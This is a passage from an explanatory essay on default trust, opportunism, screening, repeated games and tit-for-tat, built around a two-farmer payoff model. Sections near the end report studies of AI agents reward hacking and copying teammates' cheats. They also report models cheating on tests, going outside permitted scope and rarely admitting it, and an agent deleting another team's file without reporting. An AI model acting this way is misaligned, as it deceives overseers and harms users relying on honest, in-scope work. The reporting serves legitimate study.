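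In another pair of studies, with 121 and 97 students, both players got $5 if the trustor refused and $10 if the partner honoured her trust. A partner who abused it got $15 and left her with nothing. When the trustor moved first, 63% and 56% of students trusted, but only 31% and 36% cooperated when Dunning and colleagues presented the same payoffs as a simultaneous choice. The students were a little more pessimistic about their partners in the simultaneous version, but not enough to explain the gap.

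If this account is right, screening people costs money and may also offend them, as when someone asks a new neighbour for references. Reluctance to offend can also stop people from protecting themselves. Dunning and colleagues cite research in which clients found it harder to turn down financial advice after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of bad faith.

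### Learning from people one refuses

A trustor who refuses everyone never finds out how many of them would have been honest. Suppose a farmer begins as if she had already met one honest neighbour and one cheat, so that her estimate of h is one half. If the next neighbour cheats her, her estimate falls to one third. This is below 0.4, so she stops dealing with anyone. If 80% of her neighbours are in fact honest, one farmer in five will stop after a single deal. She will earn 4 a year when trusting would have earned her 8 on average, and she will never discover the mistake from her own dealings. A farmer who trusts too readily soon discovers hers, because she keeps dealing and sees how often she is cheated.

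Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this explanation in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched 56 short videos of possible partners and decided each time whether to hand over €7.50, which could grow to €30. Some participants learned what a partner had done only if they had trusted that person, some learned it either way, and some got no feedback. Participants expected 52% of the partners to share the money, but 80% did. Those who got feedback on everyone raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money about 70% of the time. The other two groups remained more cynical. Paying participants for accurate estimates did not remove the error.

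People with long experience of dealing with others can be just as pessimistic. PsyPost reports a study in which managers predicted that 55% of people would lie in a die-rolling game, 25 percentage points more than did.

One-sided feedback is probably the best-supported part of the case for default trust. But the participants in *Why So Cynical?* became less cynical because someone gave them information, including about people they had refused to trust. A cautious farmer could get much the same benefit by watching how her neighbours treat other people.

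The 1995 investment game tested something similar by giving a second group of players a summary of how the first group had behaved. Trustors in the second group sent only about 20 cents more on average, but they made an average profit of $1.10, while those in the first group made a small loss. Trustors who sent all $10 got back an average of $13.17, compared with $10.20 in the first group. The difference in returns was only weakly significant.

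When the farmer can't see how other people's deals turn out, trusting a neighbour at worse odds can be worthwhile because it shows her whether he is honest. Suppose she will deal with the same neighbour twice, and he is either always honest or always a cheat. If she trusts him the first time, she will know whether to trust him the second time. If q is her estimate of the probability that he is honest, trusting him first gives her an expected 10q the first year and 4 + 6q the next, against 8 for refusing twice. She should therefore try him if q is above 0.25, whereas a single deal would require q above 0.4. With five later deals, the threshold falls to 0.1. The calculation assumes that a neighbour who is honest the first time will stay honest, and an opportunist could exploit that assumption.

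People can also avoid strangers by sticking with partners they already know. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe (1998), in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, ran an experiment in each country and found that uncertainty about others led people to commit to particular partners. People who scored high on general trust did this less. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that general trust frees people from relationships that are safe but closed.

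Safety of this kind has an opportunity cost. Suppose the farmer has a reliable old partner who gives her 10 every year, and strangers offer deals worth 15 if they keep their word and nothing if they don't. Dealing with strangers is better on average if more than two thirds are honest. If 80% are honest but she thinks only half are, she will stay with her old partner and forgo an average of 2 a year. However, having a good partner raises the share of strangers who must be honest for dealing with them to be worthwhile. Without him, she would get only 4 by refusing, and the threshold would fall to about 27%.

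In *Social Networks and General Trust*, Suzuki (2006) notes that some later research outside the laboratory did not support Yamagishi's theory. One possible reason is that many people have both close partners and wide networks, so they don't have to choose between them.

### Cooperation as a habit

The psychologist Rand (2016), in *The Cost of Cooperating*, argues that for many people cooperation is an intuitive default. In his models, people sometimes meet partners they will see again, and sometimes have one-off dealings in which they would gain by cheating. Working out which situation they are in takes time and effort. If dealings with future consequences are common enough, the best strategy is to cooperate out of habit, and to stop and think only when doing so takes little time or effort. On this account, default trust saves people time and effort on thinking as well as on screening partners.

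Rand's main evidence comes from games in which players can contribute money to a common project. He pooled 51 experiments from 20 laboratories, with more than 15,000 participants. When selfishness clearly paid, people the experimenters led to rely on intuition contributed 17% more than people they led to deliberate.

The replication record is weaker. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of the original experiments in 2017, following a preregistered plan. Across all participants, those told to decide quickly contributed almost exactly as much as those told to wait. The expected difference appeared only when the analysts excluded people who had not kept to the time limits, including about two thirds of those told to hurry. If naturally cooperative people also decide faster, excluding the slow ones from the group told to hurry would create a difference even if hurrying had no effect.

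If the theory is right, many trustees will honour trust out of habit, but some will cheat once they have had time to realise they can get away with it. These experiments measured contributions, so they show little about whether people are intuitively willing to rely on someone else.

### How trust can improve a partner

So far h has been a fixed fact about the neighbours. But Pettit (2004) argues in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* that trusting people can change how they behave. Someone who openly relies on a partner shows him that she thinks well of him. Most people like others to think well of them, and he will lose her good opinion if he cheats her. Trust can therefore give even a partner of doubtful character a reason to behave well. *Trust Responsiveness* adds a similar idea to game theory to explain why people keep faith when they would gain more by breaking it.

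Suppose only 30% of neighbours would honour trust anyway, but a fifth of the others would do so if someone showed faith in them. Showing faith then raises the share who honour trust to 44% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), which makes trusting better than refusing. Screening could undo this effect, because asking for references shows a lack of faith.

The mechanism works only under certain conditions. The partner must know that the trustor is relying on him and that she could have done otherwise, since asking is no compliment when a farmer has nobody else to ask. He must care what she or some onlooker thinks of him, and that person must be able to find out what he did. He must also believe that her good opinion is sincere. If he suspects that she is relying on him only because the odds are good, or flattering him to keep him honest, he has little esteem to lose. Pettit doubts that people who know each other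 only through the internet can meet such conditions well enough to justify confidence.

Some experimental results fit Pettit's account, particularly the finding that people honour trust less when nobody can see what they do. Others suggest a simpler explanation. Kovacs and colleagues found that generosity in the dictator game was a better predictor of how much trustees returned than the study's measure of reciprocity, so generous people may have given money back whether or not they felt trusted. Trust-responsiveness is plausible, but it would be unwise to rely on it when trusting someone who is otherwise a bad risk.

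Hieronymi argues that the usefulness of trusting someone is not a reason to think him trustworthy, and that the more a person relies on such reasons, the less she really trusts. This objection doesn't undermine default trust as a way of dealing with a partner, which doesn't require any particular belief about him. It may undermine Pettit's mechanism, if the partner can tell real trust from trust adopted because it is useful.

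### Cooperation without trust

In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, the economist Williamson (1993) argued that "trust" is a redundant word in commerce, because businesspeople weigh gains and losses and add safeguards where the risks are high. On his view, if the trustor deals with her neighbour because 10h is more than 4, she is taking a calculated risk, and calling it trust makes it sound warmer than it is. He wanted to keep the word for close personal relationships, in which people deliberately avoid calculating.

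The thresholds above are open to this objection, because they would be the same without the word "trust". But default trust is a policy of dealing with people without screening them first, and people can use calculation to decide whether to adopt it. Williamson's account is also doubtful as a description of how people decide. Participants in Dunning and colleagues' research handed $5 to strangers at odds they said they would refuse in a lottery. His account may better describe firms with lawyers and large sums at stake.

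In *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argued more broadly that modern societies get most of their cooperation from laws, organisations, professional rules and social networks. Their disagreement with the view that cooperation needs default trust is partly about definitions. On Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest, people can trust only those whose reasons they know something about, so dealing with a stranger hardly ever counts as trust. But Cook, Hardin and Levi also make the factual claim that people can cooperate on a large scale without thinking well of strangers.

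Lin and Gelfand give some support to that claim. Trust in strangers was higher in more individualistic countries, with another average correlation of 0.37. They argue that in less individualistic countries, close, committed relationships provide assurance instead, and that researchers mistake this for an absence of trust because their surveys and games mostly measure trust in strangers. More than two thirds of the studies in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis used samples from North America or Europe.

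Richer countries tend to report more trust, but trusting may not have made them rich. Johnson and Mislin found that ethnic divisions and income inequality, which researchers often associate with weaker social ties, were linked to lower trustworthiness in the trust game but had no significant link to how much trustors sent. A society may benefit more from people being trustworthy than from people expecting others to be.

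### The case for caution

Being cheated may hurt more than losing the same money by bad luck. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser in which people, on average, required a 37% chance of winning before they would risk a lottery, but a 54% chance that a partner would be trustworthy before they would risk trusting one. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called the difference betrayal aversion. A later study only partly replicated the finding, and betrayal aversion is hard to reconcile with the participants who trusted strangers at odds they would not accept from a lottery.

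For someone who does feel this way, the pain of betrayal belongs in the calculation. If being cheated feels as bad to the farmer as losing 2 extra units, S falls from 0 to −2 and her threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Her caution may also benefit others. In the experiments reported in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, groups that included betrayal-averse people had more reciprocity and more profitable exchanges than groups without them, possibly because partners behave better when they can't assume they will be trusted.

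Error management theory offers a second defence of caution. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* explains that, on this theory, people may underestimate others because wrongly distrusting someone is safer than wrongly trusting them. This defence works only if trusting a cheat is the worse mistake. In the farmers' game, the trustor loses 4 by trusting a cheat and 6 by refusing an honest neighbour, so a bias towards trust would do less harm. If being cheated left her with −20 instead of 0, her threshold would be 0.8 and she would be right to be wary. But the threshold already accounts for the size of the loss, so if she also lowers her estimate of h to be safe, she counts the same danger twice.

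Caution may still make sense for people who are bad at spotting cheats. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2018) found that more competent people were cynical only in societies where cynicism was warranted, while less competent people were cynical everywhere. They suggest that blanket cynicism may protect people who would otherwise be easy to deceive. Such people could do better with a quick, reliable check, if there is one.

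### When the argument holds

People can cooperate productively without default trust by relying on close relationships, institutions or payment on delivery. Still, a person does best to deal without screening when most of her possible partners are honest, she can afford the loss if she is cheated, and a check would cost more than it is likely to save. Many small deals between strangers meet these conditions, and people who are too pessimistic will miss some of them. Large, irreversible deals usually call for at least some screening.

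The claim also depends on her willingness to stop trusting. In *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues conclude that trust works best as a conditional strategy, in which a generally trusting person still responds to the situation.

Even then, the share of honest people among those she meets may differ from the share in the population. Cheats have good reason to seek out someone who is known not to screen. If 90% of the people who approach her are honest, trusting earns her 9 and screening 8.4. If more cheats learn that she doesn't screen and the honest share falls to 70%, trusting earns 7 and screening 7.2. Trusting is then no longer her best policy, partly because she has followed it.

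## Opportunism and how it destroys surplus

Once a trustor starts screening, she spends resources on vetting people and turns some neighbours away, so cheats make her worse off even in years when nobody cheats her. Economists call these cheats opportunists, a term Oliver Williamson defined more narrowly than selfishness but more broadly than fraud.

### Self-interest with guile

In 1975 Williamson defined opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". Guile covers lying, cheating and stealing, but also subtler conduct. In *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993), he includes telling less than the whole truth, keeping to the letter of an agreement while breaking its spirit, and deliberately causing a breach of contract.

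Someone can be entirely selfish without being opportunistic. Williamson imagines a world in which everyone candidly discloses relevant information and keeps promises to cooperate. They would still use every advantage they started with, including a monopoly. So a seller who openly holds out for a high price is only bargaining hard, and the buyer knows what she is agreeing to.

Wathne and Heide (2000), in *Opportunism in Interfirm Relationships*, also exclude misunderstandings, honest disagreements about a contract, changes both sides accept, and breaches for which the other party gets compensation. They use legal scholar Ian Macneil's test of whether an action goes against the principles of the relationship it occurs in. By this test, exploiting a partner who can't afford to leave is opportunism only if the two had some understanding, written or not, that neither would do so.

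For the two farmers, the distinctions work out like this:

| What the neighbour does | Opportunism? |
|---|---|
| Says in spring that he wants the use of her cart as well as a day's work | No, he is bargaining openly and she can refuse |
| Breaks his leg and can't come | No, he is unable to help |
| Comes a day late because he misheard | No, it is an honest error |
| Leaves at noon, sincerely believing they agreed on half a day | No, they disagree about the terms |
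| Leaves at noon, knowing she meant a full day but never said so | Yes, he keeps to the letter and breaks the spirit |
| Promises to come, knowing he will be away | Yes, he hides his inability |

In practice, the last case can look like incompetence. Wathne and Heide retell a magazine's account of Lear Corporation, which won the contract for the seats of the 1996 Ford Taurus, then missed deadlines and delivered parts that did not work. According to this account, Lear was short of engineers and knew when it signed that it couldn't do the job, and it was opportunistic because it kept quiet about that.

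The definition of opportunism fits laboratory games less well. A stranger in the investment game who keeps all the money has not promised or hidden anything. He is an opportunist only if he and the sender shared an expectation that he would return some. Experiments therefore measure defection, which may include a good deal of selfishness that is not opportunism.

### Agreements that fail without guile

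Williamson wrote that without opportunism, most complex contracts and most company hierarchies would disappear, because honest partners would fix any gap in their agreement when they came to it.

Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, accepts that opportunists exist but rejects this claim. He describes four ways an instruction can go wrong. The giver may express it badly, the receiver may understand it differently, the receiver may decide to do something else, and whatever the receiver decides to do may turn out wrong. Only the receiver's decision can be opportunistic, and even a decision to do something else may have another motive, such as a moral objection or a belief that the instruction would hurt the company.

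Hodgson gives the example of a British assistant in an American company who showed her boss a one-page document. He told her to "post it", meaning on the notice board, but she put it in an envelope and mailed it.

Honest people can repair many such mistakes by talking, as Williamson would expect, but some losses are irreversible. If two honest farmers have different days in mind, the corn may have rotted by the time they find out. Even if everyone were honest, people would want some way to confirm arrangements, so Hodgson seems right that guile can't fully explain contracts and supervision.

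His point also affects how a trustor should react when a deal fails. Suppose 90% of neighbours are honest and the rest always cheat, but one honest neighbour in ten fails to turn up because of a mix-up. The trustor gets the help she was promised 81% of the time. When a neighbour doesn't come, the chance that he is a cheat is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If she drops everyone who fails her once, nearly half of those she drops will be honest. Asking what happened takes little effort, though a cheat can also claim there was a mix-up.

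### Active and passive forms

Wathne and Heide divide opportunism by whether a party does something it shouldn't or fails to do something it should. Before a deal, the passive form is withholding information, as Lear did. The active form is lying. Suppliers to General Motors, for example, alleged that its purchasing chief exaggerated their rivals' bids to make them bid lower. Once a deal is under way, the form also depends on whether circumstances have changed:

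| | Circumstances as expected | New circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | Evasion: a franchisee skimps on quality | Refusal to adapt: a soft drink bottler won't take part in a new promotion |
| **Active** | Violation: a distributor sells in a territory its contract forbids | Forced renegotiation: the bottler demands concessions for taking part |

The bottler examples come from the "Cola Wars" of the 1980s. Coca-Cola and Pepsi-Cola needed to change products and prices quickly, but many independent bottlers resisted or charged for their cooperation. Both companies eventually moved towards their own distribution systems.

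A partner can be vulnerable because she can't see what the other side is doing, or because she can't leave without losing money. Monitoring helps only with the first problem. The bottlers refused openly, so watching them more closely would have changed nothing. A neighbour who asks for the cart in spring is bargaining, but if he asks at noon on harvest day, with a storm coming, he is forcing a renegotiation. The trustor knows exactly what he is doing and may have to agree anyway.

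### Where the surplus goes

The direct result of cheating in the farmers' game is that the trustor ends up 4 units worse off than if she had refused, and half the possible surplus is never produced.

If 30% of neighbours are opportunists, a perfect check that costs 1 unit is just worth paying for, so the trustor screens. She deals with the honest 70%, creating a surplus of 12 with each, and refuses the rest. The average surplus is 0.7 × 12 − 1, or 7.4.

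| | Trustor's average payoff | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No opportunists, she trusts everyone | 10 | 12 |
| 30% opportunists, she trusts everyone | 7 | 10.2 |
| 30% opportunists, she screens | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 30% opportunists, she refuses everyone | 4 | 0 |

When she screens, nobody robs her, but 4.6 of the possible 12 units are still lost, 1 to the checks and 3.6 to the deals she never makes. Someone who counted only thefts would conclude that the village had no problem with opportunists. Wathne and Heide make the same point about companies, which divert resources to control and pass up valuable deals.

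Whether screening is good for the village depends on whether a cheat's gains should count. In the table, screening raises the trustor's payoff by only 0.2 and lowers the surplus from 10.2 to 7.4. But the 10.2 includes an average of 3 units a deal that the cheats take. Without their takings, the trustor and the honest neighbours share 7.2 if she trusts everyone and 7.4 if she screens.

Honest people can also pay for others' cheating through higher prices. In Williamson's model, a supplier charges more when it has no protection against a risk, and refuses to deal if the risk is too great. If the trustor charged every neighbour 3 units in advance, she would average 10 again. Honest neighbours would be left with 7 and cheats with 11.

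### The market for lemons

In the worst case, nobody makes a deal and the entire surplus is lost. The economist George Akerlof described this case in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars. Sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so every car has to sell at the same price.

Suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. Buyers who can't judge a car's quality might offer $7,500, which is what the average car is worth to them. But owners who value their cars at more than $7,500 will keep them. The remaining cars are worth an average of $3,750 to their owners and $5,625 to buyers, so buyers lower their offer to $5,625. More of the better cars leave the market, and the price has to fall by another quarter. This continues until nothing is for sale. Although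 no buyer has bought a bad car, an average surplus of $2,500 a car is lost.

Wathne and Heide cite Akerlof in their discussion of Lear, because hiding one's true quality before a deal is passive opportunism. Buyers can be unable to judge quality even when no seller lies, because sellers may say nothing or, like an honest owner of a good car, may be unable to prove what they say. Akerlof counted the honest business that dishonest sellers drive out as part of the cost of dishonesty.

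The market in this example wouldn't collapse if each car were worth at least twice as much to a buyer as to its owner. Every owner would sell at $10,000, and buyers would still be willing to pay it. Actual used-car markets also have inspections and guarantees. The model describes markets where the gains from trade are modest and buyers can't tell good sellers from bad.

### Copying the cheats

So far the share of opportunists has been fixed at 30%. But a cheat who meets a trusting farmer earns 14, while an honest neighbour earns 10, and people tend to copy whoever is doing better.

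Suppose the village starts with 90% honest neighbours, trustors deal with everyone, and one honest neighbour in ten switches to cheating each year. The honest share, h, falls to 81% after one year and 73% after two. After seven years it is 43% and the average surplus has fallen from 11.4 to 8.6, but trusting is still slightly better than refusing to deal. In the eighth year h drops to 39%, below the 40% needed for trusting to be the better choice, so anyone who knows this refuses to deal and the surplus drops straight to zero.

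Nothing in the model then leads the village back to cooperation. Cheats and honest neighbours all earn 4, so nobody has a reason to copy the honest ones. The trustors are right to refuse, and they would have to lose money for some time to make honesty profitable again.

Screening changes this, because a cheat whom everyone screens out earns 4 while an honest neighbour earns 10. People who copy higher earners then tend to become honest. Some of the checking that seemed to waste surplus therefore helps prevent the collapse. It works only while trustors keep screening, and a clever cheat may behave well until they stop.

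*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can spread among AI agents even without a visible reward. "Reward hacking" means passing an automated check on a task by cheating. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

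The habit also carried over when agents were given a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. If agents copy cheats that failed, the payoff comparison in the village model understates how fast cheating could spread among them. However, these agents were teammates cheating on a test, and none was abusing another agent's trust. A trading partner that loses money has more reason to react than a teammate.

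### How common opportunism is

Williamson (1993) wrote that most people go about their business most of the time with little thought of opportunism, and that contracts protect this majority from "a determined minority". In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) said that most people will do what they say most of the time, without calculating whether they will gain by it. He expected trouble mainly when something unforeseen happens and the stakes are high.

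That makes his view of human nature hard to refute. It also means h isn't a single number, since a neighbour who is reliable with a day's work might not be reliable with a farm.

Although opportunism is an influential idea, Wathne and Heide note that relatively few studies had measured it. They favour an earlier judgment that it is neither ubiquitous nor very unusual. The industry cases they collected, from padded expense reports to unnecessary car repairs, show that it happens in many trades but not how often.

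In the laboratory experiments described earlier, the share of partners who honoured trust was sometimes 80% or 90% and sometimes much lower. The share also depends on who or what is trusting them.

### People who exploit machines

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues used a trust game much like the farmers' game. Each player got 30 points if the trustor refused to trust the trustee, and 70 if the trustee honoured her trust. If the trustee abused it, the trustee got 100 and she got nothing. The 600 participants in Japan and 604 in an earlier study in the United States each played either this game or a Prisoner's Dilemma once, with another person or an AI agent.

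The figures below are for trustees, who chose knowing that their partner had already trusted them:

| Share of trustees who honoured trust | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

With these payoffs, trusting is worthwhile if more than 43% of partners honour that trust. An AI agent that trusted the American participants would have averaged about 24 points, less than the 30 it could have had by refusing to trust them. In Japan, it would have averaged 39. Americans expected cooperation from an AI partner as often as from a human one in this game, so they weren't protecting themselves against an unreliable machine.

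Guilt may be part of the explanation. Americans who had exploited an AI agent in either game reported an average guilt of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.5 for exploiting a person. Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent reported 2.5. Karpus and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. People in Japan may, for instance, have been more concerned about their reputation, or thought more about some human behind the machine.

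The Japanese result does not rule out exploitation of AI partners. The 10-point gap between human and AI partners was not statistically significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed across the two games. There is better evidence that the gap was smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game. The difference between the countries was not significant in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

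Other research is consistent with the American results. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. In one experiment, bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned that their partners were bots.

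These studies show very little about dealings between AI agents, because people did the exploiting. The AI agent in the experiment by Karpus and colleagues cooperated as often as human players had. Its points went to nobody, so participants could reasonably think that cheating it hurt no one. Cheating a shopping agent, by contrast, would hurt the owner whose money it spends. Still, the studies suggest that such an agent may face a lower h than its owner would, and shouldn't assume that people will treat it as they treat each other.

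### AI models that cheat on tasks

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It gives each of 20 models an average rate across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a rate of 62.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models with the lowest rates.

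Faisal also gives the example of an agent assigned to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A person who did this knowingly and kept quiet would be an opportunist. But Hodgson's objection applies here, because a careless person might do the same thing, so the result alone doesn't show guile.

The UK's AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated, and that when testers asked about it, the models called it wrong less than half the time. They may have been concealing the breach, or they may not have seen it as one. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower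 bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

Impossible tasks seem to provoke cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment with versions of common tests that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Instructions against cheating help, though not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that a list of prohibited actions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The warnings increased cheating in four models.

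These rates don't measure the share of opportunists among AI trading partners, because the models were cheating on tests or cutting corners on jobs for their users, and none was holding another agent's money. A model with a low rate might still abuse trust when its owner would profit, and a high rate may partly reflect tasks that invite shortcuts. Also, h describes a population of honest and dishonest members, whereas copies of one model are more like a single person who cheats in some situations, so a trustor would need to know which situations. Gray Swan's figures do show very large differences between models, so knowing which model a partner uses could be valuable.

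### Does suspicion produce opportunists?

In *Bad for Practice* (1996), the management scholars Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran argued that Williamson's theory could be self-fulfilling. They distinguished opportunistic behaviour from the attitude behind it. Surveillance and penalties reduce the behaviour by making it less profitable. But employees also take these controls as a sign that the company distrusts them, so they feel less loyalty and become more willing to cheat when they can. Managers see this, conclude that their suspicion was right, and add more controls.

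Hodgson quotes the historian Sanford Jacoby as saying that a presumption of innate opportunism "is fatal to trust". Wathne and Heide describe how the owner of the 7-Eleven franchise in Japan used computerised cash registers to track store managers, and one operator compared it to being enslaved. They cite two studies in which monitoring independent firms seemed to encourage opportunism. But in another study, companies' own sales staff, whom the companies could monitor more easily, were less opportunistic than independent agents.

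Wathne and Heide suggest that employees accept some monitoring as part of the job, while an independent firm may see it as a breach of the relationship. This would make the harm depend on whether people regard a control as legitimate. It would also limit Ghoshal and Moran's argument, which was mainly about what happens inside companies. (Employed and independent sales staff may differ in other ways too.)

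Williamson had already argued for candour about opportunism in 1993, and his reply, also from 1996, was subtitled *The Case for Candor*. He thought ignoring opportunism was the dangerous course, because it leads people to design institutions that work only if everyone behaves well. His main example was the long debate about socialism, in which economists asked whether planners could allocate resources efficiently and mostly ignored what officials would do with their power. He also rejected the idea that expecting opportunism means practising it. Machiavelli advised princes to break their promises because others would, but Williamson called this a primitive response and argued that a wiser prince gives and receives credible commitments.

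He thinks safeguards exist to protect honest people. He quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that sanctions exist less to make most people obey than to protect those who obey willingly from those who won't.

This answers the charge that he thinks everyone is a crook, but not the causal claim that h itself may fall when people meet suspicion. How much that matters depends on how many people a safeguard offends and how much the safeguard was worth. With 30% opportunists, screening earns the trustor only 0.2 more than trusting, so if it turned more than one in 21 honest neighbours into cheats, she would do better to trust everyone. If half her neighbours were already opportunists, screening would have to turn more than a third of the honest ones before trusting everyone became the better choice. Ghoshal and Moran's warning therefore weakens, and Williamson's advice becomes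 safer, as the share of opportunists rises. A deposit that both farmers pay may cause less offence than a check on only one of them.

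## Retaliation and punishment

A trustor who meets the same neighbour every harvest can threaten never to help him again if he cheats her once, instead of screening him or asking for a deposit. Whether this threat keeps him honest depends mainly on w, the chance each year that they will have another harvest together.

### How future dealings make honesty pay

A neighbour who always returns her help gets R every year, for an expected total of R/(1 − w). If he cheats now, he gets T once and P in every later year, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

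w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For the farmers this is (14 − 10)/(14 − 4), or 0.4. A farmer who cheats gains 4 units now and loses 6 in every later year they would have had together. When w is 0.4, they would have two thirds of a later year together on average, so the gain and the loss are equal. A larger gain from cheating requires a longer expected relationship. If he could take 34 units instead of 14, w would have to be at least 0.8.

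The trustor is then relying on assurance, since her neighbour behaves well because of what he stands to lose. The calculation assumes that she sees the cheating at once, that neither of them knows which harvest will be the last, and that he believes her threat. If she needs two harvests to notice, he collects 14 units twice before she stops, and w has to be at least 0.63. Finding out may also take her time or money. If he has secretly sold his farm, he has no later harvests to lose, whatever value of w she assumes.

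He also has some reason to doubt her threat. Suppose he cheats her in half of all years, at random. If she keeps helping him, he averages 12 units a year and she averages 5, which is still more than the 4 she gets by refusing. Her threat deters him only if he thinks she would give up a unit a year to stop him. He might also cheat once and then propose a fresh start, pointing out that they each lose 6 units a year while she refuses. If he expects her to agree, the threat does little to deter him.

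People can sometimes turn a one-off exchange into a repeated one. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends dividing a one-off dilemma into small portions, with some uncertainty about which will be the last. Two farmers who swap single mornings of work risk only a morning each time, though they still have a reason to cheat at the end if they know which morning is the last.

### Tit-for-tat

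Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the one with the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entries, where the entrants did not know how long each game would last.

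Tit-for-tat's first move is a form of default trust, because the program cooperates without any information about its partner and stops cooperating as soon as the partner defects. Its later moves resemble default trust less, because in a tournament the program receives a record of every move its partner makes without any monitoring effort.

Axelrod thought tit-for-tat succeeded because it was never the first to defect, retaliated, forgave, was not designed to beat its partner, and was easy to understand. It can't beat its partner, since it never defects more often than the partner does. It won by doing fairly well with nearly everyone, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other.

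The rules also suited a program that starts by cooperating. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperation can be worthwhile if w, the chance that the game continues after each move, is at least 0.5. He set it at about 0.997, so games had an expected length of 289 moves and losing the first one hardly mattered. Similarly, a farmer has little to lose by cooperating once with a doubtful neighbour if she expects many harvests with him.

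Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to run on modern computers and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod might have had a different winner by chance. The program that originally came second dropped to twelfth. Knight and colleagues also added many newer strategies and concluded that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat. Axelrod's result therefore holds up for the programs he had, but it doesn't show that tit-for-tat is the best strategy against all opponents.

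### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat has a serious weakness when players make mistakes. Suppose two farmers both use it in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, and in the second year one of them misremembers the day:

| Year | First farmer | Second farmer | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps | Helps | 10, 10 |
| 2 | Helps | Stays at home by mistake | 0, 14 |
| 3 | Stays at home in return | Helps | 14, 0 |
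| 4 | Helps | Stays at home in return | 0, 14 |

They keep taking turns staying at home, and each averages 7 units a year instead of 10. Only another mistake can end the pattern, and it may leave them both at home. If each occasionally errs at random, in the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, so each still averages 7, however rare the mistakes are.

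A generous version of tit-for-tat forgives a defection with some fixed probability, g. Each time one farmer has a reason to retaliate, there is a chance g that she helps anyway and the chain ends. A single mistake therefore leads to (1 − g)/g retaliations on average. The drawback is that someone who always cheats a generous player gets 14 whenever she forgives him and 4 when she doesn't:

| Chance of forgiving (g) | Average number of retaliations after one mistake | Constant cheat's average payoff |
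|---|---|---|
| 0 | No end | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 12 |

A partner who cooperates gets 10, so in a long relationship a player can forgive up to 60% of his defections before he does better by always cheating. With Axelrod's payoffs, always cheating beats cooperating only if the player forgives more than half of defections, but defecting occasionally beats it if she forgives more than a third. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations whose members made mistakes, and found that tit-for-tat helped cooperation get started but was then replaced by a generous version that forgave about a third of defections.

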